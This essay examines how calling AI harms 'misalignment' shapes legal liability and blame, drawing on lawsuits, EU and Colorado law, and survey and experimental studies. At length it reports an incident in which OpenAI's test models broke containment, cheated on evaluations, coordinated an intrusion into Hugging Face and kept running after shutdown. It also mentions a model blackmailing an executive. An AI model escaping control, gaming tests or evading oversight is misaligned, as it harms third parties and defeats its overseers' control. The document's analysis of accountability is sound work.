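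Slee thinks "alignment" is the new catch-all category for generative AI, as "content" was for social media. Many countries had separate rules for journalism, advertising to children, pornography and what a doctor says to a patient. Social media companies called all of it "content" and avoided many of those rules. Uber and Airbnb used "sharing" in a similar way when they argued that the usual rules about work and paid accommodation didn't apply to drivers and hosts. Slee says legislators who allowed companies room to innovate ended up permitting "liability laundering", which "comes from the separation between the company and the technology it develops".

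Slee marks the essay "under construction", and it breaks off soon after he introduces liability laundering. He says he will look at earlier new boxes before addressing alignment directly, but he never does. He also allows that this time might be different, since a threat to humanity would deserve a new box if anything did. His argument about alignment is therefore a hypothesis, supported by examples of other words.

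His best example also shows that the hypothesis lacks a legal mechanism, because the word "content" didn't protect social media companies by itself. In the United States they relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, under which a website isn't treated as the publisher of what its users post. A developer that calls its model misaligned has no such statute, so although the word can affect how people talk about an accident, a judge still has to decide whether someone was negligent or a product was defective.

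### The old boxes in court

So far, people harmed by chatbots have mostly sued under existing doctrines. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes them as applying familiar claims, such as negligence and strict product liability, to a new situation. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), the companies in Garcia's case argued that software and AI tools were by definition outside product liability law, and Judge Conway rejected the argument. The companies made this argument without using the word "alignment".

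The judge held that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports. A claimant who says only that a chatbot gave misaligned answers is complaining about what it said, which may not count as a product defect. The claimant would do better to identify a design decision, such as making the chatbot pass for a real person. The word "misaligned" could therefore weaken a case if the claimant used it instead of describing what the company built.

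The ruling came before any jury had heard evidence. In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle this lawsuit and those of other families, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Lawyers can cite the ruling, but it doesn't bind other courts and didn't establish that the app was defective.

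The cases against OpenAI may produce something firmer. The National Law Review reports that a San Francisco court coordinated twelve of them in February 2026, and the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists Raine's case. In April a federal judge allowed a separate wrongful death suit to continue alongside them. That suit also relies on strict liability and negligence, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The campaign group Tech Justice Law announced three more suits in October.

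A case from the same month resembles the pharmacy example. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to stop taking the medicine that was keeping her alive. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their claim that it was in effect practising medicine without a licence. Their lawyers chose the language of a profession, which jurors already understand. A claim that ChatGPT had departed from its developer's intentions would have left open whether those intentions were good.

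### Europe and Colorado

The European Union has extended its existing product liability rules to cover software, including AI, through its revised Product Liability Directive. Wolf Theiss' *Software, digital products and AI* describes this as the first time that software, whether sold alone or inside another product, has fallen under Europe's strict, no-fault regime. The new rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, so a pharmacy's AI agent that went on sale that November would still fall under the old rules. The directive originally gave a slightly different date, which has since been corrected, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*.

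Claimants will also find it easier to prove a defect. Reed Smith lists wider duties to disclose evidence and presumptions in the claimant's favour. These may help the patient more than any label for the agent's behaviour, because the supplier holds the training records and test results. Member states must write the directive into national law by the same date. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only about a third had published draft bills by June. The delay is unlikely to produce very different national rules, because the directive leaves countries little room to depart from it.

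Colorado has done something closer to what Slee fears, though without using "alignment". In May 2026 the state replaced its broad AI Act with a narrower law on automated decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, lending and health care. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). According to the state's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (Colorado General Assembly), the law gives individuals no new right to sue, but sets rules for how courts divide fault between developers and deployers (the businesses that use a system) in discrimination suits.

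The developer and the deployer each pay according to their share of the fault. Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* explains that the developer is liable only if the deployer used the system for its intended purpose. If the pharmacy's agent turned down repeat prescriptions more often for disabled patients, a court could divide the fault between the supplier and the pharmacy, because approving prescriptions is the agent's intended purpose. If the pharmacy had used the agent to choose between job applicants instead, the supplier would owe nothing. Neither company could use a contract to shift liability for its own violations to the other. These rules wouldn't help the patient with the bleed, since nobody discriminated against her.

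The law refers to what people intended the system to be used for, not to whether it behaved as intended. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) connects a system's use to how its developer documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted it. This partly solves the problem that Großmann raised about redefining intentions after an accident, because a court can read an advertisement but can't observe what a developer had in mind.

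The bill also requires developers to tell deployers about "known limitations", including circumstances in which deployers shouldn't use the system. This duty is useful, and more specific than a promise that the system is aligned. But the supplier that never tested its agent with a queue could truthfully say it knew of no problem with queues, so a duty to disclose known limitations works best alongside a duty to look for them.

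### Where lawmakers do use the word

"Alignment" does appear in laws about the most advanced models. The European Union's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" in a recital, one of the introductory passages that explain a law's purpose. The accompanying code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, treats misalignment with human intent or values as one way people could lose control of a model. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, instead describes dangerous things a model might do, such as evading the control of its developer or user. Companies must also report a model that deceives them to get round their controls, if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

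California's wording is easier to apply, because an investigator can establish that a model disabled a monitor without settling what its target was. The European wording covers more, including failures that nobody has thought to list. Neither law gives the pharmacy's patient a claim for damages. Both add duties towards regulators and leave the old liability rules in place, so they don't support Slee's fear. A developer might still try to use its compliance with the code as evidence that it had taken reasonable care, and if courts accepted that too readily, his fear would start to come true.

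The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the American Congress, is the proposal that comes closest to making misalignment itself a ground for liability. According to the newsletter Transformer, it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A developer that offered the usual excuse, "we never intended that", would then be conceding part of the claimant's case. Much would depend on whose intention counted. If the pharmacy's manager told the agent to skip a check, he intended the result but the supplier didn't. The patient would want the court to consider the supplier's intention, and the supplier would want it to consider the manager's.

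### How legal scholars have taken up the word

Some legal scholars have embraced "alignment" because it describes something lawyers have long done. The law already has rules for getting one party to act on another's behalf, as in employment, trusts and companies. In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (2026), Jack Boeglin of the University of Pennsylvania complains that people use law only to penalise AI systems after they misbehave. He wants developers to also train systems on the legal principles that govern how people serve one another.

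He divides the alignment problem into control, orientation, divination and ethics, and illustrates them with a hotel booking. A user asks ChatGPT for the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on a night when rooms cost $1,000 because of the Indianapolis 500 motor race. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, would require the system to stay within its authority (control) and to serve the user rather than earn its developer a bigger commission (orientation). Contract law would help it work out what the user reasonably meant (divination). Criminal law would forbid it to blackmail the hotelier for a cheaper room (ethics).

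Boeglin wants to fill the new word with the contents of the old boxes, which is nearly the reverse of Slee's new box. His main reasons are practical. Judges have tested legal rules on real disputes for centuries and recorded the results in texts that a model can learn from. In a democracy, the law also has a better claim to public acceptance than principles that a company writes for itself. He admits that some rules may not suit machines. Human agents must avoid conflicts of interest because they are tempted to favour themselves. An AI system may have no such temptation, but he argues that its developer may well have one.

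Boeglin also defines alignment narrowly. If a system understands what people want, tries to do it and fails, he calls that a failure of capability. The distinction is useful to researchers but would matter much less to the patient. Her injury would be the same whether the agent skipped the check or misread the result, and she would still need to prove negligence or a product defect.

Boeglin suggests that courts deciding liability should look at a system's "alignment profile". He thinks the user might be the right person to pay for harm to others if the system is fully under control, serves only its user, understands the user correctly and leaves moral choices to the user. The developer might be if it has kept much of the control, or if the system often misunderstands its user. He describes these profiles as the result of "intentional design choices", and wants courts to look closely at how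 developers make them. His use of "alignment" draws attention to the people who trained the system, which is the opposite of what the word's critics expect.

The suggestion could give a supplier a reason to sell an agent that skips a safety check whenever a manager tells it to, since the agent's obedience would move liability to the user. Boeglin can reply that such an agent would fail another part of his test, because he also wants courts to consider whether a system's profile follows the law's principles, and the law doesn't tell employees to obey every order. He presents these ideas as preliminary. Courts would also need reliable evidence of a system's profile, and the developer usually has most of it.

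Boeglin thinks regulators could go further than courts and treat every kind of misalignment as a risk, even if it causes no concrete harm such as a financial loss. An inspector could then order the pharmacy's supplier to fix the agent after the log showed 40 missing checks. Of the 40 patients, only the one who bled would have much of a claim in court.

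## One incident described in four ways: OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026

The pharmacy is fictional, but people have used all four vocabularies to describe a real incident. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies agree that this happened, but they have been less consistent about what to call it, and OpenAI has changed its description twice.

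### From "security incident" to "misaligned models"

Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) published a notice headed "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The heading makes OpenAI, whose models broke in, and Hugging Face, which they broke into, joint subjects of one sentence, as if both had suffered the same bad luck. OpenAI mentioned alignment only among the remedies, but it also reported that the models had been trying to cheat on their test, so it was already describing behaviour it had not intended.

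Six days later, Hugging Face gave its technical account a more pointed title, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). "Intrusion" implies a victim, and "frontier lab" identifies the kind of company the agent came from.

OpenAI adopted the language of alignment on 26 August, when it wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models had taken actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Unlike many uses of the word, this one specifies what the models were misaligned with. But the goals of the tasks are an odd choice, because the models pursued the answers to those tasks far too hard. They exceeded the limits on how they could get the answers and departed from OpenAI's purpose in setting the test.

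In September OpenAI put the incident on a page with a broader title, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. It wrote that it had first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue", because the models had compromised another company's platform, but had since concluded that the models were "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". It now described security incidents as one "manifestation" of a wider risk. Another was "agent spam", its name for models posting on other people's websites.

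New evidence probably explains part of the change. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, shows that Hugging Face also revised its account several times in July as it learned more, and OpenAI spent weeks studying the reasoning its models had written down. But the new label also let OpenAI include events that weren't security breaches. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports an update of 25 September on data that agents had sent to outside services. OpenAI had found 53 cases of agents putting users' images on image-hosting sites at unlisted links, which the affected users might prefer to call a privacy breach.

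### A label that affected disclosure

By then the choice of label had already mattered in another case. On 4 September Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki earlier in the year. Outside researchers had found about 17,000 posts there, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) described events on the wiki that closely resembled those leading up to the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI had not told the public about the wiki events.

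Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* gives OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI said it had followed "a traditional security incident response playbook" for the Hugging Face incident and gone public a day after learning that its models were involved. It had considered the wiki "an instance of misalignment" similar to others it had already described. In other words, there was an established routine for telling outsiders about security incidents, but not about misalignment.

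The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts the distinction because only the Hugging Face case had security consequences for a third party. But the wiki also belonged to a third party. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki incident for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with Hugging Face, so they may have adopted the label afterwards as a justification. OpenAI has promised rules for reporting misaligned behaviour.

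According to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026), California and New York require companies to report a safety incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

### "Rogue", "lost control" and "malfunction"

Reporters preferred the word "rogue". Fortune's *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (2026) used it without attributing it to OpenAI. Others attributed it to the company, as in Fatimah (2026), *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). But OpenAI's notices of July and August never use the word, and the statement Fatimah quotes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, refers to "a significant security incident". A week later, Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI said "its rogue agent" had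 accessed four accounts, but the company had written "the models".

A rogue is someone who knew a group's rules and abandoned them, so the word implies that the machine has a will and was once loyal. A column in Fortune (2026) argued that such language is convenient for AI companies if it persuades the public that their agents act autonomously. That may well be true, but in this case the language seems to have come from journalists.

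Booth's headline, "How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model", makes the company the subject. "Lost control" implies that OpenAI had a duty to keep control, as a driver does with a car. Researchers also use "loss of control" for a long-feared scenario in which people can no longer restrain an AI system, so a reader who knows that meaning may think of the end of the world before a badly run test.

Some reporters pointed to OpenAI's own failings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, blamed "rogue OpenAI models", but added that they had acted without employees' "direction, oversight, or, for several days, even awareness", all of which OpenAI ought to have provided.

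*OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, called the event a "malfunction". An AI system wrote the entry, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as an official view. "Malfunction" suggests that something stopped working, but OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software, and they were very good at it. By August, the monitor's automatic summary in *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) used the language of the headlines, referring to "rogue AI agents".

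### The argument that such words build a company's defence

Stephanie Nguyen, Erie Meyer, Adam Pickersgill and Mihir Kshirsagar published the fullest criticism of this vocabulary, *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, on 3 November 2026, alongside a longer report from Princeton University. Their argument has four steps.

They begin by denying that a model's output reflects any intent, knowledge or agency of its own. It results from human decisions, and people at OpenAI set both the goals and the limits. Secondly, they say that what failed were conventional safeguards, and that nothing suggests these agents were impossible to control. Thirdly, they list what OpenAI did over 64 days:

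- On 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the internet against the rules, and nobody shut anything down.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff advised that the test didn't have to stop.
- On 5 July another alert revealed a serious compromise of an internal system. OpenAI applied partial remedies and resumed the tests on 7 July.
- From 10 to 13 July the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.
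- On 20 July OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible. It shut down the research models on 23 July, stopped training two days later, and found a last copy still running on 29 July.

Finally, Nguyen and colleagues argue that investigators who start by asking why the model behaved as it did accept the company's preferred account, in which the event was novel and nobody could have anticipated it. Those investigators "risk building the company's defense for it". Nguyen and colleagues want them to start with what the people in charge decided and what they were responsible for. Gravestein writes more bluntly that "misalignment" moves accountability "from the maker of the technology to the technology itself".

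The list of decisions is the strongest part of the argument, and it holds without the first step. An employer can be liable for what its employees do at work, even though employees have intentions. OpenAI would have to explain why it resumed the tests even if its models had intentions.

OpenAI's own findings support the second step. The company estimates that a monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. It had similar monitors at the time but hadn't switched them on for these tests.

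The critics' wording can mislead as well. They head the May entry "Initial warning signs ignored", which suggests that people understood the signs and carried on anyway. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July alert didn't know what the other team had seen. That might be just as negligent, but it is a different failing and needs a different remedy. Nguyen and colleagues also write that the tests "allowed" the agents to reach the open web, though OpenAI had failed to prevent this rather than given permission for it.

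The fourth step is weaker for "misaligned" than for some other words. A company that wants to claim surprise would do better with "unprecedented", OpenAI's word for the incident in July. The September vocabulary connects the incident to earlier ones. In its statement about the wiki, OpenAI admitted that it had seen "early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways" before the Hugging Face incident. A lawyer for Hugging Face could use that admission as strong evidence that the danger was foreseeable.

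Nguyen and colleagues are more persuasive about which questions get attention. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the incident independently, but they studied the agents' behaviour and motives. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the resulting report did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or of its internal investigation. OpenAI therefore remained the public's main source on its own conduct. Researchers who specialise in AI behaviour were bound to focus on the agents, so somebody else has to examine the company's safeguards and its investigation.

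### The official inquiries

Several public bodies have begun to. On 3 November Nguyen and colleagues described these inquiries as current:

- a United States Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley;
- the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law;
- a coalition of state attorneys general;
- separate inquiries by the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida.

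California had served an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, and Florida had asked a court for a temporary injunction.

Nguyen and colleagues complain that much of the public language around these inquiries slips into talk of rogue agents. For example, *The Agents are Escaping*, in the newsletter Free Systems, asked how people were going to "hold agents liable", although an agent has no money to pay damages. But despite the headlines about rogue models, the officials' own announcements, to which Nguyen and colleagues link, named OpenAI as the target of investigation. Alabama and Montana announced investigations of the company over a "data breach", and Hawley announced one into OpenAI "for hacking". Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's AI safety law, called the incident a "crime".

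### What OpenAI's staff knew

The investigators will want to hear from OpenAI's employees, one of whom told Booth anonymously that "related incidents have been happening for a while" and that the company always tries to patch the holes but can't patch them all. Attack Surface AI cites media reports that OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to incidents like this one. Nguyen and colleagues add that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. They find this telling, but don't show that the researchers were fired for raising the alarms.

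OpenAI had also publicly pledged to pause development if its models reached the level of danger that its published policies call "critical". Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) in July that the models appeared to have reached that level. The pledge is a good standard for judging the company because OpenAI chose it before the incident.

### Four descriptions of one event

| Description | The event in one sentence | Subject | Question | Evidence wanted | Remedy |
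|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | The models pursued answers in ways that OpenAI had not intended. | The models | What in their training led to this, and where else will they do it? | Training records, the models' written reasoning, repeat tests | Training that rewards a model for stopping or asking |
| Professional failure | Managers and researchers let the tests continue after warnings. | Managers and researchers | Who knew what, and what would a careful person have done? | Messages, minutes, testimony | Clear authority to stop a test, and protection for people who object |
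| Engineering failure | The test environment did not contain the models it was built to hold. | The test environment | Which barrier was missing or weak? | Network plans, logs, records of earlier escapes | Stronger isolation, constant monitoring, automatic shutdown |
| Legal wrong | OpenAI failed to keep its models out of another company's systems. | OpenAI | What does it owe, and to whom? | Proof of fault, where the law requires it, and of the damage | Compensation, penalties or a court order |

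The 27 June advice that the test didn't have to stop is relevant to every row. An alignment researcher would want to know what the agents were doing that day. A professional tribunal would ask who gave the advice, and an engineer would ask why the alert didn't stop the test automatically. A lawyer would use the advice to show that OpenAI had notice of the danger.

Some people have argued that one description should replace the others. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026) writes as a security engineer and calls the incident "a major security operational failure". He argues that engineers have known for decades to assume that any such test environment will eventually fail, and that OpenAI didn't. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to audit nuclear plants, told Booth that people at those plants have a very different idea of what counts as safe. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging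 Face Hack*, calls it "a systems problem more than an alignment problem" and would like an account of it in the dry style of an air crash report.

Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that the debate has neglected the basic question of who should pay. He proposes strict liability under the existing American rules for ultrahazardous activities. If courts agreed, Hugging Face's claim would depend little on whether the models or the managers were at fault.

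### What better containment would leave in place

One reply to the engineers is that stronger containment doesn't change the model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* argues that better infrastructure and safeguards "will not be enough" as models become more capable. He says developers would have to fix the training, and that nobody knows how. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the event a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its makers didn't intend.

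The study of the models' behaviour revealed things that a network plan would not have shown. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Agents that couldn't solve a problem rarely gave up, and some took increasing risks. OpenAI also found that attempts to cheat had become more common during the training of the model mainly responsible for the incident, and that the training had rewarded them. Repairing only the test environment would not have removed this learned behaviour from the model.

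In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) describes how much the independent investigation changed her mind, although she follows the subject professionally. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately. She and her fellow investigators found that about 700 agents, all meant to work alone, had joined in the attack.

Anthropic also reported three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests, according to TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn't disappear*. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, told Scientific American that the pattern suggests a stubborn problem rather than a quirk of one company's training. The companies have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent it, he said, "and they still can't do it". If he is right, replacing OpenAI's managers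 wouldn't be enough to solve it. But the companies train their models in similar ways under similar commercial pressure, so the pattern doesn't show that management is irrelevant.

OpenAI reported that the models were over a hundred times less likely to attack the infrastructure around the test when they ran with the instructions and software that it gives its customers. The critics can argue from this that the behaviour depended on a setup that people chose. Alignment researchers can answer that the same model still behaves badly in the wrong setup, which somebody will eventually provide.

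The findings about training also involve human decisions. OpenAI decided what to reward. It also gave its agents tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and it didn't teach them that it was all right to stop. Saying "the models were misaligned" can therefore begin an inquiry into management.

### Does OpenAI name its own decisions?

The August post says "we did not extend the powerful safeguards" that protect customers to all internal tests. It admits "weaknesses in how we responded" and says some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". It concludes that the incident "should never have occurred". The post also promises clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that the rules in July weren't clear enough.

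But the post leaves out who acted at the most awkward point in its account. It says that in early July "cybersecurity evaluations resumed", then a few paragraphs later describes the same event as "we restarted cybersecurity evaluations". It doesn't explain who made that decision, what they knew or whether anyone objected. It also deals with misalignment first and introduces the missing safeguards as "another factor". Air crash reports usually identify people by their jobs and set out what each of them knew, and OpenAI could have done the same without naming anyone.

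OpenAI also used the word "misalignment" to explain why it was restraining itself. Mowshowitz quotes Altman as saying in August that the company was slowing its training because unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". A company that used the word only to avoid responsibility would be unlikely to give it as a reason for delaying its own products.

### A model accused of cheating

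The UK AI Security Institute used a blunter word, "cheating", that July. Porcaro mentions its report that a model had tried to break into the institute's own test infrastructure to find answers to an impossible test. The report's web address includes the words "cheating behaviour". OpenAI's first notice likewise said its models were looking for information they could use to "cheat the evaluation".

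If a person did the same thing, people would be more likely to call it "cheating" than "misaligned." "Cheating" is also more specific, because it always involves breaking the rules of a test.

But the word makes the model look even more like the only wrongdoer, as if it were a student in an exam. It leaves out the developers who rewarded similar behaviour in training and the people who set a test that no model could pass honestly.

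## What experiments and surveys show about words and blame

A reader who learns that a model "cheated" may blame the model because of that word, or might have blamed it whatever the report called its behaviour. An experimenter could find out which by giving two groups the same account of an accident with one word changed. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that swaps "misaligned" for "defective" or "negligently built". Researchers have tested other words, though, and have asked whom people blame when an AI system does harm.

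### Who knows the word

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how well they knew various terms. A third had never heard of "the AI alignment problem" or had only heard of it, while 47 percent said they knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. The alignment field's more technical terms were less familiar. 63 percent knew nothing about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. But 43 percent knew nothing about empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in machine learning.

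Only about 10 percent of the people Field emailed replied, and people already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. About 9 percent of respondents were safety researchers. The figures may therefore overstate how well AI experts in general knew the term. Still, the term had probably become better known since early 2022. Someone who interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers at that time recalled that most had not heard of AI alignment.

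Field asked how well people knew the term, not what they thought it meant. An engineer who trains chatbots to follow instructions and a researcher who fears an AI takeover could both truthfully say they knew it well.

An earlier survey of machine-learning researchers, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), asked about "AI safety" instead. Only 3 percent said they were not familiar with it at all, and 15 percent said they were very familiar. The survey's description of safety included making AI systems "better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions", which many researchers would now call alignment. Sixty-eight percent wanted the field to have a higher priority, compared with 47 percent in a similar 2016 survey, although according to the paper, different definitions might explain some of the rise.

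Both surveys covered researchers, so they can't show what "alignment" means to jurors or government ministers, the people critics most fear the word will mislead.

### Changing the name of the machine

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) showed in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* that the term used for a system affected how people pictured and evaluated it, including how much they trusted it. They collected ten terms that researchers had used for systems that make decisions or help people make them, including "algorithm", "computer program", "robot" and "sophisticated statistical model". In their first study, 397 people rated what a term described on qualities such as complexity, controllability and likeness to a human. In the second, 622 people read short stories about decisions at work, such as hiring, taken from an earlier experiment, with different terms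 in place of the original "algorithm".

However, participants rating a system's qualities in the first study knew only its name. Langer and colleagues point out that people with little information about a system must rely on whatever stands out in the description. Someone reading a full accident report has much more information. The ten terms also name kinds of machine, and none implies that anything has gone wrong.

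"Trustworthy" is closer to "aligned", because both words can praise a machine as if it had a good character. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy (2025) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, then asked them to evaluate scenarios about AI in cars. In 2024 Nanna Inie and colleagues tested whether describing AI systems in human terms made people trust them more. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither experiment found an overall effect on people's judgments. Both experiments suggested that effects might depend on the technology and exact wording.

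### Describing a machine in human terms

Hou and colleagues then ran their own, larger test. They recruited Americans with no background in computer science and excluded those who failed a reading test, which left 815. Most read seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems, such as the software that suggests films on Netflix. Half of these readers got a version that described the systems in human terms, and the other half got the same content in plainer language. For example, the first version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the second referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

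The plainer versions also reworded many sentences to present the AI system as a tool that somebody used. In the human-like version, for example, recommendation systems influenced what people bought, while in the plainer one companies used the systems to influence what people bought. The experiment therefore comes close to testing the criticism that making the machine the subject of a sentence hides the people behind the machine.

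Before and after reading, participants considered short cases, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer wrong information. They ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by how responsible each was. On average, they ranked the user most responsible and the AI system least, whichever version they read. The language had little or no effect on these rankings or on views about losing control of AI, losing jobs to it, testing it for safety or its overall impact on society.

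Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the same data, because an ordinary significance test could not have supported the conclusion that there was little effect. A nonsignificant result can mean that there is no effect or that the sample was too small to detect one.

Suppose a coin is either fair or weighted to land heads three times in four. If four tosses produce two heads, that result is 1.8 times as likely with the fair coin, which is only weak evidence that the coin is fair. If twenty tosses produce ten heads, the result is about 18 times as likely with the fair coin, which is good evidence. A significance test of whether the coin is fair would give a non-significant result in both cases, so it would not distinguish the weak evidence from the good evidence.

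Hou and colleagues compared the hypothesis that human-like language has no effect with the hypothesis that it has an effect, probably a fairly small one. For the responsibility rankings, which run from 1 to 3, they assumed a typical effect of about a quarter of a rank. They treated a Bayes factor below 3 as inconclusive, one above 3 as moderate evidence and one above 10 as strong evidence.

In the combined data for the two technologies, people's rankings of the AI system were 7.3 times as likely if the language had no effect as if it had one. The ratio was 6.4 for the developer and 6.7 for the user. Someone who initially thought an effect and no effect equally likely should now be about 88 percent sure that the language didn't affect the AI system's ranking.

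This evidence is only moderate, and it is weaker for language models alone, where the factors were 2.6 for the user and 2.8 for the AI system, both inconclusive. When Hou and colleagues repeated the calculation assuming any effects would be half as large, the factors fell to 1.5 and 1.6. The experiment is therefore much better evidence against a large immediate effect on blame than against a small one.

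A finding of no effect also means little unless the experiment could have detected one. To check this, Hou and colleagues gave a fifth group of 97 people openly alarming articles about AI, including Anthropic's account of "agentic misalignment", in which a model tried to blackmail an executive. These readers' opinion of AI's impact on society fell by 0.4 points on a five-point scale, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a real change. They also lost some confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of 37. One reading session was therefore enough to change some opinions.

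But even the alarming articles had no clear effect on how people ranked responsibility. Hou and colleagues found moderate evidence of no change for the user and the developer, and an inconclusive result for the AI system. This isn't surprising, since learning that AI might be catastrophically dangerous gives people little reason to reconsider who is at fault when a chatbot gets a restaurant's opening hours wrong. The check worked for the questions about society and safety testing, but it didn't show that the responsibility rankings could register a change, which makes the finding of no effect on blame less secure.

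Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. They leave open whether human-like language has an effect after months or years of exposure.

Field tried a similar test on experts, who each read one of four passages about AI. One came from Stuart Russell's 2014 essay "Of Myths and Moonshine", in which he named the value alignment problem. The experts found this passage the most convincing, but none of the four clearly changed their opinions. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each passage, so Field would probably have detected only a large effect.

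### How much people blame the machine

People can blame an AI system without being prompted by a word like "misaligned". Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American participants to judge a fictional crime. In the story, a user asks an AI system to "generate money quickly", and the system decides by itself to hack into bank accounts. In the first study, 50 people rated each party's blame from 0 to 100. They gave the AI system an average of 78.4 and the user 45.

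Carro and Lagnado then changed the story in several ways. The table shows the average blame for each party in the first study and some of the later ones.

| What happened | AI system | User | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asked for money and the AI chose to hack | 78 | 45 | Not in the story |
| The user told the AI to hack | 47 | 87 | Not in the story |
| The AI chose to seek money and chose to hack | 73 | 49 | Not in the story |
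| The user told the AI to hack, and the developer had released it despite knowing it could help with such attacks | 49 | 88 | 78 |
| The user asked for money, the AI chose to hack, and the developer had not tested it properly | 68 | 36 | 82 |

Participants distinguished between misuse and misalignment without needing either word. They mostly blamed the user when the user had ordered the crime, and the AI system when it had chosen the crime itself. They did not blame the AI more when it had also set its own goal, which was to get money to gain influence over society. That goal is close to what some researchers fear most from misaligned AI.

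The bottom row is the most relevant to the argument about "alignment". In the first three versions, participants could blame only a user and an AI system. When the story also described a careless developer, they blamed the developer most, significantly more than the AI that had carried out the theft. They still blamed the AI heavily, so blaming it did not stop them from blaming the developer.

Critics who say that talk of misaligned machines moves blame away from developers often seem to assume that the total amount of blame is fixed. Carro and Lagnado's participants rated each party separately, so they could blame everyone. The user was the party blamed less in the version of the story with a developer, with an average rating of 36, compared with about 50 in a comparable version without one. The developer may not account for the whole difference, because the version without a developer also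 said that the user wanted the money for a political campaign, and the other version left this out.

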